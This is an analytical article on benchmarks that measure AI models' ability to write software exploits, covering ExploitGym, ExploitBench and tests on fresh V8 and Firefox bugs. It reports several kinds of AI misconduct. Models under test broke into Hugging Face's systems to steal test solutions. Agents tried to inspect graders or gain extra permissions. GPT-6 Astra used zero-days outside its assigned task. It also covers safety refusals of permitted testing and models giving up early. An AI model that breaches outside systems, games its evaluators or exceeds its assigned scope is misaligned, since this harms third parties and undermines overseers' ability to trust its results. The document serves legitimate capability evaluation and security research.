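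Kernel bugs are clearly harder to exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 6 per cent of them and GPT-5.5 on 11 per cent, while no other model exploited more than one. Wang and colleagues give several reasons. All the programs on a machine share the kernel's memory, so the layout of that memory is hard to predict. Many kernel bugs depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control. A different version or configuration may require a different exploit, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong. They regard success on the kernel as an especially important sign of advanced ability. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on this measure, although it was well behind overall.

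GPT-5.5's successful attempts cost an estimated $23 each on average. Including failures, the average over all 898 bugs was $34.55, so the whole run cost about $31,000, or $259 for each working exploit. The same calculation gives about $1,300 per exploit for Opus 4.6, which succeeded 15 times. Wang and colleagues do not give costs for Mythos Preview.

### More time, more models, more exploits

The two-hour limit affected some models much more than others. Wang and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 up to six hours per bug. Opus 4.6 had nearly all of its roughly 15 successes in the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview improved fastest in the first hour but was still finding new exploits well after two hours, with no clear sign of levelling off. A longer limit would therefore have increased Mythos Preview's lead, and a shorter one would have reduced it.

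The models also exploited different sets of bugs. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exploited 91 bugs. Mythos Preview exploited another 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 exploited 29 that Mythos Preview did not. The weaker models exploited four more, bringing the total for the two-hour runs to 190 different bugs. The six-hour runs raised the total to 239.

Wang and colleagues think the limited overlap suggests that the models use different strategies. They may be right, but some of the difference must be luck, since each model had only one attempt. If a model had an even chance of exploiting each of 240 bugs, it would exploit about 120 in each of two separate runs, but only about 60 would be the same, even with the same strategy. Comparing two runs of the same model would show how much overlap to expect from chance alone. The explanation matters less to someone who only wants as many exploits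 as possible, because running several models would produce more either way.

### When agents used a different bug

The two leading models often captured the flag through a bug other than the one they were given. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, and the judge credited 157 of them as using the intended bug. GPT-5.5 captured 210 and received credit for 120. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of captures through the intended bug (54 of 65), and GLM-5.1 had the lowest (4 of 11).

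Wang and colleagues read some of the runs to find out why. Usually the agent had noticed a more powerful flaw near the one it was studying and switched to that. In a few runs it decided that the given bug was not exploitable and looked for another by reading the source code or fuzzing the program.

Mythos Preview had 31 per cent more successes than GPT-5.5 on the intended bugs, but captured only 8 per cent more flags. A tester who counted only flags would have found the two models nearly equal at breaking into the target.

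Wang and colleagues count only exploits of the intended bug so that they can compare agents on the same task, and because defenders often want to know how serious a particular flaw is. They note that an agent may already know about flaws in old versions of a program, so the number of extra flags is not a count of newly discovered vulnerabilities. But an attacker doesn't care which bug works, so runs that used a different bug still count as successes when judging the danger to an out-of-date server.

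### Turning the defences on

Wang and colleagues then switched on standard defences and reran each model on the tasks where it had succeeded. Userspace programs got address randomisation and stack canaries. V8 got address randomisation and the engine's own sandbox, which is meant to contain an attacker who has corrupted JavaScript data. They also randomised the kernel's location in memory and restricted a feature that exposes more of the kernel to ordinary users.

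| Model | Successes with defences off | Userspace, defences on | V8, defences on | Kernel, defences on | Total, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The other four models together | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the attacks, including all of those by the weaker models. They also widened Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, from 1.3 times as many successes to more than twice as many. Most of that difference came from V8, where Mythos Preview kept 17 of its 38 successes and GPT-5.5 kept only 3 of its 27.

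The 45 successes probably understate what Mythos Preview could have done with the defences on, because it never tried the other 741 bugs under those conditions. It would have failed on most of them, but not necessarily all. Suppose an agent can exploit a certain bug in 50 per cent of its attempts with the defences off and 25 per cent with them on. Under this procedure, it has to succeed with them off before it can try with them on, so it would be credited with a success with them on only 12.5 per cent of the time, rather than 25.

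The same luck makes the defences look somewhat more effective than they are. If Mythos Preview had tried its 157 bugs again with the defences still off, it would probably have failed on a few of them, so luck accounts for some of the drop from 157 to 45.

The 17 successes on V8 were against a small program that contains only the JavaScript engine. In Chrome, the engine runs inside a further sandbox, which an attacker would also have to escape to take over the computer.

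### Four success rates for one model

These results allow at least four different success rates for Mythos Preview, and each is correct for a different question.

| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How many of all the bugs did it exploit, with defences off? | 157 of 898 | 17.5% |
| On how many targets did it run its own code, using any bug? | 226 of 898 | 25.2% |
| How many of the bugs that can be exploited did it exploit? | 157 of about 584 | About 27% |
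| How many of the bugs did it exploit both with defences off and again with them on? | 45 of 898 | 5.0% |

For a maintainer who wants to know how many crash reports an agent could turn into working attacks, the relevant figure is 17.5 per cent, provided that the reports resemble those in the benchmark. For someone worried about an agent attacking old, unprotected software, it is 25.2 per cent. The 5.0 per cent figure is the most relevant to well-protected systems, although it is a minimum.

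The 27 per cent figure comes closest to measuring skill because it leaves out bugs that no one could exploit. It is also the least certain of the four, because it relies on Epoch AI's assumption that 65 per cent of the bugs allow code execution. The researchers' own estimate is 60 to 70 per cent, which would put the rate between 25 and 29 per cent. The figure also applies only with the defences off. Fewer bugs would be exploitable with them on, but nobody has estimated how many, so the 5.0 per cent figure can't be corrected in the same way.

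None of the four rates gives credit for partial progress. An agent that gains the ability to read and write anywhere in a program's memory but can't run its own code gets the same score as one that does nothing. Wang and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations, along with the absence of Windows, iOS and Android software.

### No answer key and no human scores

The share of exploitable bugs is uncertain because Wang and colleagues did not supply a working exploit for every task, which would have been extremely difficult. The models together exploited 239 bugs, so at least 27 per cent of the set is exploitable. If Epoch AI's assumption is right, roughly 345 more are exploitable, but no model managed to exploit them in these experiments.

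Wang and colleagues see one advantage in this: models can't have learned complete solutions that don't exist. That argument is weaker for the kernel bugs from kernelCTF, because Google makes winners publish their exploits. The judge should reject a copied exploit, but an agent that has learned the general approach from a published one may be harder to spot.

Nobody has given these tasks to people under the same conditions, so it isn't known whether a success rate of 17.5 per cent is better or worse than an expert's. Finding out would be very expensive. At the RAND median of 22 days per exploit, a team working through all 898 bugs one after another would need about 54 years, and many of the bugs wouldn't lead to a working exploit.

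It would be more practical for experts to try to exploit a random sample of 50 bugs, which at the same rate would take one team about three years, or a dozen teams a few months. Their success rate would provide both a human baseline and an independent estimate of the share of bugs that are exploitable. With only 50 bugs, that estimate would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and it would be too low if the experts missed possible exploits.

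Without human times, the two-hour limit has no particular meaning in terms of skill. It mostly reflects what the researchers could afford, and it also makes the score depend on how fast a company's servers happen to run the model. (ExploitBench limits the number of turns instead, and uses no AI judge.)

### Giving up and refusing

A model can also fail because it stops trying. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited only 7 bugs, while the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often decided early that a bug was not exploitable and ended the attempt. It spent an average of 14 minutes per bug, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro also tended to give up early.

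An agent can be right to give up early. If about a third of the bugs can't be exploited, the right answer on those is to say so quickly, which would also help a maintainer. ExploitGym can't give credit for this because it has no answer key, so nobody knows when Opus 4.7 was right to give up and when it missed a possible exploit.

Some models also refused tasks for safety reasons, even though the researchers had permission to run the tests. GPT-5.4 refused on 36 bugs and GLM-5.1 on 23. The access programmes remove the filters that companies place around a model, but not its trained tendency to refuse. The refusals affected at most 4 per cent of GPT-5.4's tasks, so they can't have changed its score much.

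The filters have a far larger effect. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked 88.2 per cent of attempts before the agent used any tools. In the rest, the agent averaged 4.4 requests to the model and was still examining the target, with no progress towards an exploit. Given the same instructions, the model therefore exploits 13 per cent of the bugs for an approved researcher and none for an ordinary customer. Neither result shows how well it would do for an attacker who disguised the task to get past the filters.

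Later figures from OpenAI show that trained caution can matter just as much. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with requests for advanced attack work in a test. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5 per cent of the time with the normal filters and 2.0 per cent without them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and to refuse less, complied 95 per cent of the time. When a specialised model like this scores higher on exploitation than the general one, part of the gain may come from greater willingness rather than skill.

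### From 13 to 48.5 per cent, with changed settings

Reported ExploitGym scores rose quickly after May 2026, but they do not form a single series.

| Model | Reported score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, or a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | 25.95% | Machine Heart and CyberMaterial |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | Machine Heart and CyberMaterial |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | Radar Digital |
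| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | noze |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | Radar Digital |

Two outlets attribute the 25.95 per cent score to different models. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives it as GPT-5.5's score, which would mean the model scored almost twice as high in OpenAI's test as in the original paper. CyberMaterial gives it as the score of an earlier preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, in which case both the model and the settings may have changed. More time, more attempts or a different way of checking which bug the agent used could each raise a score by this much.

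The settings had changed again by August, when OpenAI reported using a new version of the test, built in-house. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1 per cent on this version, beating both GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two models had earlier received higher scores, of 39.5 and 33.7 per cent respectively. OpenAI's version must therefore be harder, or at least stricter, and putting all the scores on one chart would show a decline that did not happen.

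One reason for the new version was security. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing on ExploitGym had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and taken test solutions from its database. Access to the solutions would invalidate the models' scores. OpenAI now runs the test in more isolated environments and monitors the agents for this kind of behaviour.

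OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the November announcement of its latest security model, stresses that the company trained the model to stay within the limits researchers set. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) reports that, in a separate test, the model left services outside its assigned task alone in 99.93 per cent of cases, and in all cases when it had extra safety instructions. The model scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, about one and a half times GPT-5.6-Cyber's score. If OpenAI used the same settings for both models, this increase is the best available evidence of progress since the summer.

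Scores with the defences off are weak evidence of how a model copes with well-protected systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by itself. Two months later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) put Astra in OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk because, with suitable tools, it could find and exploit new flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The two models' reported ExploitGym scores differ by only about 9 percentage points.

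noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which reports the model's 42.4 per cent, calls ExploitGym the hardest of three exploit tests on which OpenAI had published results. OpenAI itself had described ExploitBench as harder, because it leaves more defences on and gives the agent less information. Both descriptions can be right. A typical ExploitGym task may be easier, but a perfect score is out of reach if a third of the bugs can't be exploited.

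The share of bugs that are exploitable matters more as scores rise. Epoch AI found in June that its results hardly changed as long as it assumed that at least half of the bugs were exploitable, but the assumption makes a large difference for GPT-6 Cyber. The model achieves 69 per cent of the maximum possible score if 70 per cent of the bugs are exploitable, but 97 per cent if only half are, in which case the benchmark is already saturated.

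## ExploitBench: grading each step of an attack on a browser engine

Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench to credit partial progress, which earns nothing in ExploitGym. They published it in May 2026, within days of ExploitGym. It covers only 41 bugs, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

Both researchers have first-hand experience of this work. Brumley helped create AEG and the machine that won the Cyber Grand Challenge. Lee, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, was the top-ranked researcher in Chrome's bug bounty programme in 2024 and 2025.

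### A known bug, its fix and 300 turns

Lee and Brumley write in *Real exploitation is a ladder*, on the benchmark's website, that they started from the V8 security team's list of bugs that people had exploited at Pwn2Own, through v8CTF or in real attacks, and left out any that required another part of the browser. ExploitBench therefore largely avoids ExploitGym's problem with bugs that nobody can exploit.

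For each bug, the agent gets V8's source code from just before the fix, the fix itself, a short description, and working copies of the vulnerable and repaired engines. It does not get an input that triggers the bug. An attacker working on an N-day is in roughly the same position. Some fixes include a test that goes part of the way to triggering the bug. Lee and Brumley considered removing these tests but kept each fix exactly as V8's developers had published it.

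The standard defences stay on, including V8's own sandbox, which confines JavaScript data to one region of memory. Each model had three attempts at each bug, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of thinking followed by an action, such as running a command. In the main results, a model gets credit for everything it achieved in any of its three attempts.

### Sixteen capabilities in five tiers

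Lee and Brumley divided exploitation into 16 capabilities and arranged them in the order in which a human exploit developer would usually gain them.

| Tier | What the agent has gained | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5, coverage | It can make V8 run the faulty code | 2 |
| 4, triggering | It can make the vulnerable engine misbehave in a way that the repaired one does not | 3 |
| 3, engine primitives | It has limited control over memory inside V8's sandbox | 4 |
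| 2, general primitives | It can locate, read or change memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1, full control | It can redirect the program and run its own code | 2 |

Brumley, who is also chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, has described for the company how defenders would respond to bugs at different tiers. He says a security team would normally report a bug at tier 4 without giving it high priority, would usually be convinced that a bug at tier 2 was serious, and would want a bug at tier 1 patched immediately.

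An agent that runs its own code gets full credit for the bug even if it has not shown some of the lower capabilities, because an attacker who can run code can do those things too.

### Graders without an AI judge

Ordinary programs do all the grading. To check whether an agent has triggered the bug, the grader runs the agent's input on the vulnerable and repaired engines and compares the results. If both crash in the same way, the agent has probably found some other problem and gets no credit for a crash.

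The grader tests primitives with random challenges, such as placing a secret number in memory and checking whether the agent's program can retrieve it. DARPA's referee used a similar check in 2016. ExploitBench runs each check in three rounds, with new secrets and a new memory layout each time, and gives credit only if the program succeeds in all three.

The repeated rounds prevented agents from earning credit by submitting a fixed memory address, which might be right once but would be wrong in the next round. In an audit of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that contained such an address, and none earned credit. The audit also flagged 19 cases in which an agent tried to inspect the grader or gain extra permissions, and those attempts failed too.

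Requiring an exploit to pass three rounds in a row is a weaker test of reliability than it sounds, because an agent can submit as often as its turns allow and keeps credit for any capability it has once shown. An exploit that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing all three rounds. If the agent submits it ten times, the chance that it passes at least once is about 74 per cent.

### Where the models stopped

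The main comparison covered eight public models and Claude Mythos Preview. Each tier column in the table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which a model showed at least one capability in that tier. The last two columns give the number of bugs on which the model ran its own code and the average cost of one attempt.

| Model | Triggered the bug | Engine primitives | General primitives | Code execution | Cost per attempt |
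|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $203.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $29.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35.45 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5.41 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6.49 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

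Every model reached the faulty code on at least 38 bugs, which is unsurprising because the fix shows where that code is. Among the public models, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1, MiniMax M2.7 and Haiku 4.5 triggered some bugs but rarely or never turned them into primitives. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 built primitives inside V8's sandbox but almost never escaped it.

The sandbox was the main obstacle for Mythos Preview too. The model built engine primitives for 35 bugs, escaped the sandbox on 21 of them, and ran its own code on 18 of those 21.

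The preprint and the website differ on who tested the Claude models. According to the preprint, Anthropic was not involved in the measurements. According to the website, Lee and Brumley had no access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic ran all the Claude tests on its own systems using the benchmark's code. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, confirm the website's account and add that they sent the results and transcripts back to Lee and Brumley. Lee and Brumley then checked the results and, by their account, reproduced them, so the 18 successes are unlikely to include exploits that did not work.

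The public models' progress also depended on the type of bug. They got furthest on bugs in which V8 mistakes one type of data for another in WebAssembly, a compact format for running compiled programs in a browser. They built no primitives from bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. Those bugs depend on the interaction and timing of several translation stages. They also tend to make V8 produce wrong code rather than crash, so ordinary crash checks miss them.

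Lee and Brumley think that the type of bug matters much less for a model as strong as Mythos Preview, but the evidence for this is thin. Of its 18 successes, six were on WebAssembly bugs, three were on bugs from the compiler family, and nine were on a mixed group of older bugs that Lee and Brumley did not sort by type.

### Coaching, repeat attempts and cost

Lee and Brumley ran every model a second time with automatic coaching. The software reminded an agent to submit its work after 50 turns without a submission, alerted it when it had used three-quarters of its turns, and prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

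With coaching, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 bugs, compared with 18 without it. Of the 21 different bugs it succeeded on, 13 were in both conditions, five only without coaching and three only with it. The difference could easily be due to chance. Coaching helped GPT-5.5 build engine primitives for 22 bugs instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Failed connections to the model may explain part of Gemini's drop, because they ended about three times as many of its runs early with coaching as without.

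No human was involved in the reminders, and Mythos Preview's 21 successes are the total from six attempts per bug, three with coaching and three without. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) and The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* both incorrectly describe the reminders as human hints and credit the coached Mythos Preview with all 21 successes.

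Even the 18 exploits come from taking the best of three attempts at each bug. On the typical bug among those 18, Mythos Preview succeeded in two of three attempts. If that is also the average, a single attempt at each bug would produce about 12 working exploits, a success rate of 29 per cent rather than 44.

The main run of Mythos Preview cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 bugs, including failed attempts. v8CTF would once have paid $10,000 to the first person to submit a working exploit for each bug. But the cost of the run is an estimate, because Mythos Preview was not on general sale, and it excludes the experts' work in preparing the test.

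GPT-5.5 was far cheaper, especially in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where it cost $10 per attempt instead of $51. In Codex, it built engine primitives for 20 bugs and ran its own code on one. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might close the gap with Mythos Preview by spending more on computing. Lee and Brumley doubt it, because the public models' failed attempts ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, rather than mostly using up all their turns.

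ExploitBench's own figures don't support its argument that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the one before. In its successful attempts, Mythos Preview could typically read and write memory inside the sandbox by turn 60 and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200. Across all its attempts that escaped the sandbox, it gained its first general primitive at turn 206 on average, with fewer than 100 turns left. More turns would probably have produced more exploits, at least from Mythos Preview.

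### Why the website and the preprint disagree

Mythos Preview has three scores for the same main run. It ran its own code on 44 per cent of the bugs. It showed an average of 9.55 of the 16 capabilities per attempt, or 60 per cent. Its score on the website's leaderboard is 68 per cent, apparently because that score combines the three attempts and awards all 16 capabilities for any bug on which the model ran its own code.

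Epoch AI says its chart shows the average share of capabilities across attempts. The chart's figures could therefore differ from the leaderboard's percentages for reasons unrelated to the model.

GPT-5.5 also looks better on the website than in the preprint, partly because of how the site labels its results. The leaderboard puts GPT-5.5 in the top tier on one bug in the main condition, while the preprint reports no code execution. Both are correct, because the top tier includes redirecting the program, which GPT-5.5 did. The website also has a run that isn't in the preprint, in which GPT-5.5 used Codex with coaching. In that run, it reached the top tier on two bugs and got out of the sandbox on ten, or 24 per cent. Bugcrowd puts the sandbox figure at around 50 per cent, about twice the rate in even this best run.

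### The disagreement with ExploitGym

Lee and Brumley discuss ExploitGym at length and call it complementary to ExploitBench, but they think several of its design choices hide what a model can do. Wang and colleagues designed ExploitGym to find out how many bugs, across very different kinds of software, an agent could turn into a complete attack, and most of their choices make sense for that purpose.

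The two groups differ most clearly on partial credit. Lee and Brumley argue that a single pass-or-fail grade combines skills that human specialists learn separately. All eight public models in their main comparison would have scored zero under ExploitGym's rule. Those scores would have hidden a difference useful for anticipating the next generation of models: Gemini 3.1 Pro built engine primitives for 16 bugs, while Haiku 4.5 built them for none.

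But an average of partial credits is hard to interpret. The lowest three tiers contain nine of the 16 capabilities, so a model that gained all nine on every bug would score 56 per cent without escaping the sandbox. Mythos Preview averaged only slightly more, 60 per cent, although it took over V8 on 18 bugs. Lee and Brumley recommend looking at which capabilities a model showed rather than at the total. ExploitGym's single outcome is a cruder measure, but its meaning is clear.

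They also object to ExploitGym's AI judge because it may reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and its biases depend on the model behind it. These flaws matter more if developers also train models on the benchmark, because the models then learn from the judge's mistakes. (Bugcrowd sells such training environments to AI companies and launched them alongside ExploitBench.) Wang and colleagues could answer that a flag alone can't show which bug an agent used, and that their judges agreed closely with human experts.

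Later evidence supports Wang and colleagues on this point. In September 2026 OpenAI described a run in which GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the bug it was given, recalled a different V8 bug and used that one to run its own code. ExploitBench counted this as a success because its test for code execution does not establish which bug the agent used, although Lee and Brumley had written that their graders needed no separate check for this. OpenAI also found that the automatic grader of SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark for finding bugs in JavaScript engines, could not reliably trace the cause of a crash, so OpenAI added an AI agent to do this.

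Limiting turns has a stronger justification, because server speed affects how much a model can do in a fixed time. Under ExploitGym's two-hour limit, some models completed about eight times as many turns as others. In ExploitBench, the time models took to reach the same tier varied more than tenfold, while the number of turns varied only about twofold. But some models write about three times as much per turn as others, so a turn limit doesn't treat models equally either. Attackers also have to pay for computing and may have only days before the victim installs the fix, so limits on time and cost are closer to the ones they face in practice.

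The benchmarks also treat defences differently. Lee and Brumley keep them on because switching off the sandbox would remove the part of V8 exploitation that experts find hardest. Wang and colleagues can turn them on and off to estimate how much protection the defences give. ExploitBench's tiers provide some of the same information, but they can't show how a model would do on V8 without the sandbox.

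ExploitBench covers one engine in depth, while ExploitGym covers three kinds of software. ExploitBench therefore couldn't have shown that GPT-5.5 exploited more Linux kernel bugs than Mythos Preview did. Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that the results might not carry over to something like a web application. ExploitBench also has only 41 bugs, so one extra success raises the code-execution rate by 2.4 percentage points.

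The choice of bugs and the help given to the agent can matter more than all of this. With defences on, Mythos Preview is credited with exploiting 17 of the 185 V8 bugs in ExploitGym (9 per cent), compared with 44 per cent of those in ExploitBench. Most of ExploitBench's bugs had been exploited before, and the model was given the fix and three attempts. In ExploitGym it had to succeed once with the defences off and again with them on, and many of the bugs may not be exploitable.

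### From 68 to 100 per cent in four months

In September 2026, less than four months after Lee and Brumley published the benchmark, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5 per cent.

These are capability scores, not code-execution rates. OpenAI gave each model five attempts per bug and counted every capability it showed in any of them. A model that ran its own code in any attempt got full marks for that bug. OpenAI then averaged the scores over the 41 bugs. Lee and Brumley's main results used three attempts, so some of the rise from Mythos Preview's 68 per cent to Sol's 78.5 per cent may come from the two extra attempts.

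The distinction makes no difference for Astra, which scored 100 per cent. Code execution is one of the 16 capabilities, so a model gets full marks for a bug only if it runs its own code. Missing that one capability on a single bug would have lowered Astra's score to 99.8 per cent. Astra therefore ran its own code at least once on each of the 41 bugs, although on at least one of them it did so through a different bug.

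Sol's score can't be converted the same way. If its incomplete attacks got about as far as Mythos Preview's, 78.5 per cent would mean code execution on about 26 bugs. The number would be lower if Sol often got close without finishing.

Astra got its perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the benchmark is now saturated. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra could have learned about these old bugs during training. The run in which Astra recalled another bug supports that concern, since that bug was also one of the 41.

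Lee and Brumley do not appear to have replied publicly to Astra's result, but they warned of this problem when they launched the benchmark. On their website, they list the lack of unseen bugs as the benchmark's first limitation and suggest adding bugs disclosed after a model's training data ends. The random challenges stop a model from copying an old exploit with fixed addresses, but not from remembering how one worked. Lee and Brumley argue that models use such knowledge much as human researchers do. Cheng and colleagues report that for one bug, Mythos Preview produced a more reliable exploit than any publicly known one, so the model could not simply have copied a public exploit.

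OpenAI's comparison table has no ExploitBench scores for Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, Anthropic's strongest general models at the time, so it can't be used to compare them with Astra on this benchmark. The only Claude score it lists is 70 per cent, for Opus 5. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 30.4. Safeguards probably don't explain that difference, because according to OpenAI's launch announcement, Astra ran without its production safeguards and the Fable scores came from Mythos, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. OpenAI also removed the six-hour limit for its own models, but thought that doing so had little effect.

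### Twenty new bugs

OpenAI built an internal version of ExploitBench to find out how much Astra's score depended on familiar bugs. It used 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities from 13 stable releases of Chrome, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Agents had to run their own code in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux.

Astra scored 39.0 per cent and Sol 5.5 per cent. OpenAI said the 300-turn limit had held Sol back, and that Sol reached 11.5 per cent under looser limits. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's first score but only a little over three times its second. This is the clearest evidence that a turn limit can affect a comparison between models, despite Lee and Brumley's doubts about the effect of a larger budget. Astra also used fewer tokens, about 75,000 against nearly 140,000 for Sol, according to ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency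 response team.

Astra's score of 39 per cent on the new bugs does not show that it had memorised the other 61 per cent. OpenAI describes the new scores as code-execution rates, with no partial credit. They must also be averages over repeated attempts or targets, because 39 per cent of 20 bugs is 7.8, which is not a whole number. A model that succeeded in 39 per cent of its attempts on every bug would succeed at least once in five attempts on about 92 per cent of them. The new bugs may also be harder, since people had already exploited most of the original set and OpenAI warns that some of the new bugs may not allow code execution at all.

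The comparison between Astra and Sol on the new bugs is more informative than the fall from 100 per cent. Neither score depends on partial credit, and Astra's training data could not have included information about these bugs. During the test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks, although the task was to exploit bugs OpenAI had named.

### How the tests led to a Critical rating

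Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model's cyber capability is rated Critical if the model can either build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first model to reach it.

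Both versions of ExploitBench were part of the evidence for the rating, but neither could have settled it. The rating depends on finding unknown bugs as well as exploiting them. The original version gives the agent both the bug and its fix, and the agent only has to take over V8, not the whole browser. The test on new bugs is closer to a real attack, but it still tells the agent which bug to use.

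OpenAI's experts therefore had Astra attack a browser and an operating system without telling it about any bugs. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra could use the web and run up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours it had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, but the experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control within 12 hours.

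Testing by the security company Irregular produced weaker evidence. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a new bug Astra found in a widely used database system and exploited to run its own code. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main test, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular ran its tests without internet access, which may account for part of the difference from OpenAI's results. The system card describes successful attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, so OpenAI had to judge whether Astra could do the same to the "many" systems its policy requires.

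## Firefox and Windows: from a published fix to a working exploit

Attackers can locate an N-day by comparing the software before and after the fix and working out what the change was for. Security teams call the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it the *patch gap*. They have studied it for decades because it limits how long attackers have to build an exploit. An administrator who takes two weeks to install an update is safe only if attackers need longer than that.

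With open-source software, the gap can open before there is an update to install. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before it ships them, and it describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It also keeps its reports on fixed security bugs private until most users have the update (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026), but anyone can read the changed code.

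In 2026, Anthropic and Epoch AI ran tests on recent bugs, mostly in Firefox, as OpenAI did with its 20 new V8 bugs. Their results show more of what such tests can and can't measure.

### How fast people were

The best-known cases took weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), reports that the WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. It also reports that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used network equipment, took about two weeks in 2023. It also cites a 2020 analysis of N-days by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

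These are calendar times that run until outsiders learned of an attack or exploit, so they may have little to do with how long the exploit took to build. WannaCry is a particularly poor guide because its makers used a leaked exploit that the NSA had reportedly built before Microsoft fixed the flaw. Attackers were also using Citrix Bleed before a fix existed. Mandiant's figure is the most useful of the three because it covers a set of bugs rather than one famous case, but the set is small and seems to include only bugs that attackers exploited. RAND's median of 22 days comes closer to measuring the work itself, though RAND's developers started from bugs they already understood rather than from a fix.

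Some reported times from 2026 are much shorter. Digital Today, a South Korean technology site, reports that attackers used a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after its disclosure. They used a flaw in another product, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes, according to the same report. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security company Dream describes an attacker who had a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw became public and aimed it at government customers.

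Comparing these nine hours with Mandiant's month does not show that exploitation has become about 80 times faster. The 2026 cases made the news because they were fast, while Mandiant's figure describes a whole set of bugs. Some disclosures also explain a flaw so fully that little work remains. Measuring a change in speed would require following a similar set of bugs in both years.

### Why 181 exploits are not 181 bugs

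Anthropic started testing its models on Firefox because older tests had become too easy. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of CyberGym by late 2025. Anthropic then collected old Firefox bugs, and Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them. The team couldn't tell how many of those bugs were in its training data, so they had it look for unknown bugs in the current version. In two weeks it found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla classed as high-severity.

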